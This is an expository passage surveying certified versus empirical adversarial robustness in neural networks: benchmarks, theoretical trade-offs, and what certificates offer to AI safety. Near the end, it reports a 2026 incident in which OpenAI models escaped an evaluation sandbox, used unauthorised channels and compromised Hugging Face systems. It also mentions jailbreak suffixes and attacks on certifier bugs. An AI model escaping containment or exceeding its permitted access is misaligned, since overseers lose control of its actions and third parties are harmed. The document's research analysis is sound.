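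CTBench covers only ℓ∞ because, according to Mao and colleagues, no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms. This is true of interval bounds, since a box that contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. But Lipschitz networks are also deterministic, and they have scaled to two billion parameters.

Probabilistic certificates also need a separate ranking, because smoothing's chance of error and extra computation can't be converted into percentage points of certified accuracy. Sometimes the gap in certified accuracy is so large that this hardly matters. In a comparison by Mao and colleagues, a recent smoothing method certified at most 52.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255, while MTL-IBP certified 64.4% and 35.4%.

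### How much of the trade-off is unavoidable

Some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable when classes lie close together. Suppose an image is a single number between 0 and 1. Class A makes up 99% of the images and is spread evenly over the range. Class B makes up the other 1%, all at 0.5. A classifier that predicts B only at 0.5 has 100% clean accuracy. At ε = 0.1, however, an adversary can move every A image between 0.4 and 0.6 onto that point, and every B image away from it, so robust accuracy is 0.99 · 0.8 = 79.2%. A classifier that always predicts A has 99% clean accuracy and 99% robust accuracy. No training method can reach that robust accuracy without losing one point of clean accuracy. If every A image were more than 0.2 away from 0.5, a single classifier could reach 100% on both.

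Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in real datasets. The classes of CIFAR-10 are more than three times as far apart as robustness at 8/255 requires, as the work on ℓ∞-distance networks also found. MNIST and a subset of ImageNet had similar separation, apart from a few duplicates and noisy images in the ImageNet subset. They proved that such separation allows a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and robust, and concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods. The robust networks they tested fitted their training images much better than new ones, and adding dropout reduced this difference.

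They acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) objects that separation describes only the neighbourhood of each sample. A new photograph can be far from every image of another class and still be closer to one of them than to any image of its own class. The classifier in the proof assigns each input to the nearest class, so building it would require every image that each class could contain.

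Limited data can therefore cause a loss even when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) explains this for classifiers whose boundary is a straight line. Many lines may separate the two classes, and any of them is accurate. If the radius is as large as the separation allows, only one line is robust, and finding it takes training examples close to the edges of both classes. This may partly explain why generated images help certified training so much.

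Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, take the opposite view to Yang and colleagues. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can have when an image does not fully determine its label. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. Requiring robustness spreads each image over the ball of perturbed images around it, which makes the classes overlap more and raises the Bayes error. They estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they compare this with SABR's 62.84% at 2/255.

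This ceiling depends on an estimate of how images and labels are distributed, and nobody knows the true distribution for photographs. The adversarially trained networks in CTBench also keep 72.4% accuracy under attack at 2/255. That figure doesn't refute the ceiling, because attacks can miss failures and so overstate robustness. But if the ceiling is correct, the attacks must have missed failures on about 5% of the images.

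The clean accuracies in CTBench show roughly how much the training method affects clean accuracy. All the networks in the table are CNN-7, and the adversarial training is an improved form called EDAC.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | MTL-IBP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 | 79.0 | 54.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 36.0 |

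On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 10. At 8/255, the losses are 12 points and another 25. The adversarially trained networks are also more accurate under attack than the MTL-IBP networks in all three settings, so MTL-IBP's additional loss probably comes from making robustness provable with interval bounds, not from robustness itself. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) likewise points to the overestimated range of each neuron's output. Even the loss from adversarial training may be partly avoidable, because the method has difficulties with limited data.

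## Why certified accuracy trails empirical robustness

Certified accuracy is lower than accuracy under attack for two reasons. First, on some inputs, attacks fail to change a certified network's prediction, but the verifier also fails to prove that the prediction is stable. Second, networks trained to be verifiable are usually less robust to attacks than networks trained only to resist them.

### Splitting the gap

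Both losses depend strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, De Palma's distilled CC-Dist networks average 70.62% accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.43% certified accuracy, so about 6.2% of the test images withstand the attack but are not certified. At 8/255 the figures are 36.40% and 35.05%, so even a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points.

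Comparing each certified network with its teacher, an adversarially trained network of essentially the same architecture, measures the other loss. The table shows this comparison for one certified network per setting. Figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified | Lost robustness | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
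| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26 | 70.71 | 64.60 | 2.55 | 6.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62 | 36.80 | 35.52 | 4.82 | 1.28 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17 | 32.30 | 27.88 | 1.87 | 4.42 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.34 | 17.87 | 13.96 | 7.47 | 3.91 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap at radius 2/255 comes mostly from images that are neither certified nor successfully attacked, whereas at 8/255 it comes mostly from robustness the student lacks. On ImageNet64, this missing robustness accounts for most of the gap at a small radius too.

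The share of unsettled images also depends on the training method. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues attacked certified networks with PGD and with the verifier's search for counterexamples. At 2/255, the difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy was 0.1 points for IBP, 2.0 for SABR and 3.3 for MTL-IBP. The verifier settled almost every image for IBP, but MTL-IBP had over eight points more certified accuracy, so a small difference does not indicate a good network.

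### What the teacher's zero means

The teacher at 8/255 classifies 78.16% of clean images correctly, and its student 55.13%. With a limit of ten minutes per image, branch-and-bound certified none of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 35.8% of them for the student. If AutoAttack fails on the teacher as often among these images as in the whole test set, it failed on about 208 of the 500 that the verifier could not certify.

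The teacher's certified share of zero shows that adversarial training alone can produce a network that a strong verifier cannot certify. The teacher is not necessarily fragile, because images count as uncertified both when the verifier runs out of time and when it finds a counterexample. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from almost zero to 41.62%.

Some indirect evidence supports the upper end of this range. On certified networks at 8/255, where the verifier settles nearly every image, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 1.4 points on average. If it is equally reliable on the teacher, the teacher's true robust accuracy is about 40%. However, AutoAttack may miss more adversarial examples on the teacher. Certified networks have fewer unstable neurons, so their loss has fewer separate linear pieces to search around each image. Mao and colleagues note that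 this helps gradient-based attacks as well as verifiers.

### The records at 8/255

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger known attack. Its best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. The network is a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with 94 layers and 16 times the basic width, or about 366 million weights in the standard layout. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first on the leaderboard.

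SortNet has the best deterministic certified accuracy at this radius, 40.4%, or 41.8% with generated training images. The record for empirical robust accuracy is about 32 points higher. The network that holds it classifies more images correctly under attack than CC-Dist does without any attack.

SortNet, the best certified network, nevertheless has a certified accuracy close to the 41.62% that the CNN-7 teacher, a small adversarially trained network, keeps under attack. Nearly all of the 32-point gap between SortNet and the record for accuracy under attack therefore reflects what adversarial training has gained from larger networks, more data and better training methods.

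The difference is even larger on ImageNet. The best network in Croce and colleagues' table keeps 59.68% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.09/255, less than a fortieth of the radius used in the attack.

### How far attack results can fall

The 73.71% figure is only an upper estimate, and stronger attacks have often lowered such figures. Croce and Hein also tested AutoAttack on nine randomised defences, which add randomness to the network's computation. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for all nine, by more than 10 points in seven cases and more than 25 points in three.

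A single attack can badly overestimate robust accuracy. One of AutoAttack's four attacks is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy. On one network, its estimate was 89 points higher than that of the best of the four. The largest such error for the most reliable attack was under 12 points.

The RobustBench leaderboard excludes the kinds of defence that have failed most often. To qualify, a network must have useful gradients and a forward pass with no randomness or optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Networks trained with ordinary adversarial training can lose less of their reported accuracy when tested with stronger attacks. For example, a 2020 WideResNet in the leaderboard's data had a reported accuracy under attack of 58%, which AutoAttack lowered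 to 53.42%.

A more recent case is *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. The paper tests it with an attack designed for this defence, which was stronger than ordinary PGD but still left what the paper calls a significant gain. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives 75.28% for a MeanSparse version of the WideResNet-94-16, which would be a new record. The RobustBench table gives 73.10% for a network of the same description, and it is unclear why the figures differ. The claimed gain does not appear in the RobustBench tables, where all six MeanSparse networks score between 0.3 and 2.1 points lower than a matching network without it.

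A new attack would have to succeed on about 3,200 more of the 10,000 test images to bring the empirical record down to the certified one. Defences that obstruct attacks have suffered falls this large, but one seems unlikely for a network that relies on adversarial training. Stronger attacks will probably lower the empirical record by a few percentage points. No proof rules out a larger fall, though, which is the main reason to want certificates.

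### The gap for ℓ2 perturbations

The ℓ2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 uses a radius of 0.5. Its best network, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with images from a diffusion model, has 95.54% clean accuracy and 84.97% accuracy under attack. The nearest standard radius for Lipschitz networks is 108/255, or about 0.42, at which LipNeXt trained with generated images has 55.8% certified accuracy. Because a network's certified accuracy cannot increase with the radius, LipNeXt trails by at least 29 points at 0.5. A network trained specifically for that radius might do somewhat better.

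Clean accuracy contributes much less to this gap than to the ℓ∞ gap. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 92.7%, less than three points below that of the empirical record holder, while SortNet and CC-Dist are almost 40 points behind at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. LipNeXt's weakness is its many small margins, which cause its certified accuracy to fall from 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 to 55.8% at 108/255.

We would need LipNeXt's accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 to split the 29 points into unsettled images and lost robustness. The unsettled share could be large, because a Lipschitz certificate uses one worst-case slope for every image. Even when Tsuzuku and colleagues used local slopes, the radii they computed were well below the smallest perturbations an attack found. LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls so quickly with the radius that moderately underestimating each radius could hide many robust images.

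### Loose bounds and excessive regularisation

Loose bounds at verification time can affect only images that are neither certified nor successfully attacked, so they lower CC-Dist's certified accuracy by at most 6.2 percentage points at 2/255 and 1.4 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues' tests with different time limits showed that longer verification recovers little of this loss.

Loose bounds during training do more damage, because the network has to change until the bounds are good enough. Mao and colleagues measured how strongly training had regularised a network by the tightness of its interval bounds. At small radii, less regularised networks always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At large radii there was no such pattern, and networks with similar tightness had very different certified accuracies.

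De Palma's teacher experiments show why one cannot simply regularise less. At 2/255, De Palma gradually increased the weight of the teacher in the student's loss. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose steadily, but certified accuracy peaked and then fell because the verifier could prove less of the student's robustness. Certified accuracy peaked at a lower teacher weight with fast bounds than with branch-and-bound, so the best balance depends on the verifier.

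Regularisation reduces robustness only slightly when the task is easy for the network. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, a CNN-7 trained with TAPS has 98.58% accuracy under attack and 98.52% certified accuracy, while the best adversarially trained CNN-7 has 98.97% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, none of the certified methods in CTBench kept as many neurons active as adversarial training did. Excessive regularisation is therefore the best-supported explanation for why certified networks are less robust than adversarially trained ones of the same architecture.

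### Architecture, data and compute

The architecture itself contributes to the gap. At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is four points higher than CC-Dist's accuracy under attack, so part of CC-Dist's deficit comes from using a ReLU network with interval bounds. CNN-7 also limits accuracy, since it is 32 points below the record even when trained adversarially with no certification requirement.

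Adversarial training benefits greatly from larger networks. In a 2021 leaderboard study that used generated images, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18 (about 11 million weights), 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 (37 million) and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16 (267 million). By contrast, doubling the width of an IBP-trained CNN-7 did not help at this radius, and extra depth makes interval bounds looser.

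The effect of additional data differs between the two norms. The table compares results with and without it, in percent. The two WideResNet rows also reflect improvements in training methods between 2020 and 2023.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Measure | Without extra data | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Under attack | 57.14 | 70.69 | 13.6 |
| SortNet, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified | 40.4 | 41.8 | 1.4 |
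| WideResNet-70-16, ℓ2 0.5 | Under attack | 74.50 | 84.97 | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights, ℓ2 108/255 | Certified | 43.3 | 54.9 | 11.6 |

In ℓ2, certified networks seem to benefit from generated images about as much as adversarially trained ones, and a larger LipNeXt still improves when trained with them. More data and compute may therefore narrow the ℓ2 gap only if certified networks start to gain more from them than adversarially trained networks do. In ℓ∞ at 8/255, the evidence suggests that certified methods cannot yet make good use of more data or compute, so a lack of these resources does not fully explain the gap.

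### Difficult optimisation

Training may also fail to find good certifiable networks that exist, as happened with some of the tighter relaxations at large radii.

De Palma's results give more direct evidence at small radii. Adding a teacher to CC-IBP, with the architecture unchanged, raised accuracy under attack from 69.03% to 70.62% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 30.00% to 32.30% on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy also rose. The architecture therefore allowed better weights than CC-IBP had found alone, although the teacher may have improved generalisation rather than optimisation. At 8/255, accuracy under attack rose by only 0.3 points, well within the noise.

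Training details affect robustness enough to make certified and adversarial training hard to compare. In CTBench, a CNN-7 trained with PGD had 35.93% accuracy under attack at 8/255, slightly less than the best certified networks. De Palma's PGD-trained teacher, which has the same architecture, reached 41.62% with a different optimiser and a much shorter schedule. The difference between these two adversarially trained networks is larger than the robustness that De Palma's student lost at the same radius.

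## What norm-ball certificates offer to the safety of advanced AI

Unlike any test, a certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it covers only one kind of change within a fixed distance of one input, and researchers disagree about how much that adds to security. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends certification but concedes that few developers use it. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certificates may create a false sense of security.

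### Inputs that may already be attacked

As with patches, an attacker may already have altered the image that a deployed classifier receives. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate does not show whether an input has been attacked, because adversarial examples can have certificates too. As an extreme case, they give a classifier that ignores its input and always assigns one class a probability of 0.75. With noise of σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing would certify a radius of 0.34 around every input, including the misclassified ones.

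Mangal and colleagues prove that if a classifier abstains whenever it cannot certify a radius of ε around the input it receives, no attack of size ε or less can have changed any answer it gives. This is because the original input lies inside the certified ball.

The two theorems are compatible because only the second limits the attacker's strength. Suppose an image is a single number, the classifier predicts A above 0 and B below it, and ε = 0.5. An image at 0.6 gets a certified A. An attacker who can move it by 0.5 reaches 0.1, where the classifier abstains because the image is less than 0.5 from the boundary. An attacker who can move it by 1.2 reaches −0.6, where the classifier certifies the wrong class. No one can tell from the certificate how strong the attacker was.

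Mangal and colleagues also prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within ε, if images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and no perturbation within ε changes an image's true label. The bound applies to the distribution of clean images, which a test set only samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, certified accuracy measured on 10,000 test images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. Neither result holds if the images in use differ systematically from the test images, for example because of fog.

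### Which changes the ball should contain

Critics call the ℓp threat model too weak because it leaves out stickers and rotations, and too strong because it lets the attacker adjust every pixel, which requires complete control over the input. Mangal and colleagues treat ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, but they doubt that anyone can formally define which images look alike to a person. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Norm-ball methods do carry over to some other threats, since a range of rotation angles is a small ball in parameter space.

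The argument that norm-ball robustness is a minimum requirement is convincing, but meeting that requirement proves little about how a network handles other changes to its input. In CTBench, for example, certified networks handled shifts in brightness and contrast badly.

Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker can exploit a mismatch between norms. For example, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 does not cover a change of 9/255 to a single colour value, even though the ℓ2 length of that change is only 9/255. They suggest designing certificates for the specific threat and combining different types.

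Text has no obvious norm ball. Adding "not" to an instruction is a tiny edit that ought to change the response. The nonsense suffixes that made ChatGPT ignore its safety training in 2023 are much longer edits, but they leave the request the same. Some researchers certify text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but a limit high enough to include such suffixes would also include many requests with different meanings. An agent that reads web pages and the output of other programs may have no original input from which to measure distance.

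### Sensors and controllers

A norm ball is much easier to justify when its radius comes from a sensor's specification. If a distance sensor is accurate to 0.5 metres, the true distance lies within 0.5 metres of the reading, with or without an attacker. A controller certified to take the same action across that range does what it would have done with a perfect sensor. A separate proof must still show that this action is safe, but it need not account for sensor error.

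Cameras are a harder case because the effects of dirt or glare don't fit within a small norm ball. Mangal and colleagues cite studies of vision-based physical systems in which more accurate perception allowed stronger formal guarantees for the whole system. One of these studies also found that networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were robust. Mangal and colleagues infer that robust training can improve the safety of the system, although a correlation doesn't establish this.

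### From a certificate to a secure system

Cullen and colleagues pose six open questions about how to use certificates in practice. The table summarises the gaps and their suggestions.

| Gap | Suggestion |
|---|---|
| It is unclear how the rest of an organisation's security should use a certified radius | Treat it as one signal in continuous risk monitoring, and show it only to trusted users |
| Users cannot easily compare methods | Measure time, memory and parallelism under shared conditions for all families of methods |
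| Standard datasets differ from real applications | Test on more varied data, and explain what a radius means for each dataset |
| Certified regions are small and usually cover one norm | Enlarge them, combine certificates and cover other threats |
| Most methods concern classifiers | Extend them to other kinds of model |
| Code stays at the research stage | Build a shared open library with checks of code and proofs, as OpenDP does for data privacy |

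One proposal is to restrict access to certificates, because an attacker can use a certified radius to rule out places to search. For a Lipschitz network, secrecy probably helps little, since anyone who knows its Lipschitz constant and sees its scores can compute the radius.

The call for shared measurements is well founded, as the paper's own error shows. It describes interval bounds as needing a lot of time and memory, which is true of tighter relaxations but not of plain interval bound propagation.

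Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theatre" and say that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other security measures. This is their answer to the objection that partial protection is better than none. It is a prediction about users, and researchers could test it the way privacy researchers already study what people expect from privacy guarantees.

### What guaranteed safe AI asks of a verifier

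Some researchers want proofs about the behaviour of whole AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three components. A world model predicts what the system's outputs would cause, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

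One scale ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ordinary tests and automated searches for failures are in the lower half. Strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier quantifies how much of the space of possibilities it has left unchecked. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof that failure is impossible also qualifies. Level 10 requires a proof that people can read and check.

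A deterministic robustness certificate would reach level 9 for its own narrow claim. The main difference lies in the claim.

| | Certificate for a pixel ball | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The predicted class does not change | The system's effects stay acceptable |
| Coverage | Inputs within ε of one input | All future effects relevant to safety |
| World model | None | Required |
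| Source of the specification | Researchers choose a norm and a radius | Ideally, collective deliberation |

Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs depend on inputs. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice. Errors in that model weaken the guarantee. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, so a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%.

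Robustness certificates could still be part of such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend dividing a proof about a system into smaller claims about its components. They note that one can define safety for a whole self-driving car even though nobody can define correctness for its object detector. A bound on how much the detector's output can change might be one of the smaller claims.

The verifier also has to be trustworthy. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that powerful AI systems find the proofs, so that people need to understand only the specification and a proof checker of a few hundred lines. Robustness certifiers have not met this standard. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025), for example, Tobler, Syeda and Murray trace two weaknesses in GloRo to bugs and a third to floating-point arithmetic. Their attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the MNIST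 test images that GloRo had certified at a radius of 1.58. Someone could publish a model designed to exploit such a bug, and even users who ran the certifier themselves would overestimate the model's robustness.

Their own certifier avoids floating-point arithmetic and comes with a proof that it is correct. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives four conditions under which a safety proof protects a deployed system, and this meets one of them. Another is that the mathematical definition of safety matches what people mean by safety, and a pixel ball captures very little of that meaning.

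### Failures of frontier systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI considered this as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

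No robustness certificate would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the models misbehaved although nobody had altered their inputs. A certificate for those inputs would only have proved that the models would do the same on slightly different ones. The remedies in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* include tighter network access, confined execution, monitoring of the models' reasoning and more alignment training. Formal proofs might help with confinement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines with a proof that nobody can log in without the right credentials, but such a proof would concern conventional software and hardware more than the neural network.

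Certificates are more relevant to manipulated images. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes models that process both images and text, including those whose weights are secret, as still vulnerable to such images. Researchers demonstrate this weakness with attacks, whereas the OpenAI models caused damage outside the company.

### Certified parts of large models

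Most work on this weakness tries to improve the robustness of the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into features for the language model. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) puts adversarially trained encoders into LLaVA, an open model, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests robust encoders with ten steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255. Neither approach gives a certificate.

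The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that certifies multimodal encoders with randomized smoothing. It concludes that certification suits individual perception components, but that certifying the whole path from image to generated text is still difficult. LLaVA's usual encoder has 304 million weights and its language model has seven billion, so certifying the encoder would cover about 4% of the model's weights.

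The largest LipNeXt has two billion weights, so size alone is not the obstacle. But LipNeXt only sorts images into fixed classes, whereas LLaVA's encoder must supply features for open-ended questions. Even a 1-Lipschitz encoder would only guarantee that the features move by at most ε. Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, so the language model could still turn that small movement into a different answer. Similarly, a monitor that reads a model's internal activations could be certified against small changes in those activations, but a guarantee against small changes to the input would also need bounds on the layers that produce them.

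Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network's parts do, usually by examining one input at a time. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed bounds inside language models to study whether an attention head, one of several attention units in a layer, keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the numbers that represent the tokens change slightly.

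The method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the bounds on three weights are [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3, and the first token always gets the most attention. Without the sum constraint, the bounds would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

Earlier work had identified heads 1 and 10 in the first layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as responding to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0005, they certified head 10 on all 60 prompts and head 1 on only one prompt. The table gives their broader results for the two smallest versions of GPT-2, in percent. The last column shows how often an attack failed to find a counterexample.

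| What stays the same | Weights in the model | Radius | Certified | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top attention target, first layer | 124 million | 0.001 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| Top attention target, second layer | 124 million | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 |
| Top attention target, second layer | 355 million | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 |
| Next token, among the 20 likeliest | 124 million | 0.002 | 90 | 90 |
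| Next token, whole vocabulary | 124 million | 0.002 | 40 | not reported |

The larger model took about 45 minutes per sample. By the researchers' calibration, the radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the change needed to replace a token with its nearest neighbour, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. Beyond the first layer, the reported figures rely on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, which is evidence of soundness but not proof.

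Stable attention is not always useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1,218 weights to find repeated tokens and compared two of its heads. At a radius of 0.02, they certified one head's attention in 97% of cases and the other's in 72%. The less stable head was more useful because its attention followed the content of the input. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack to 90%, while removing the more stable head left accuracy at 100%.
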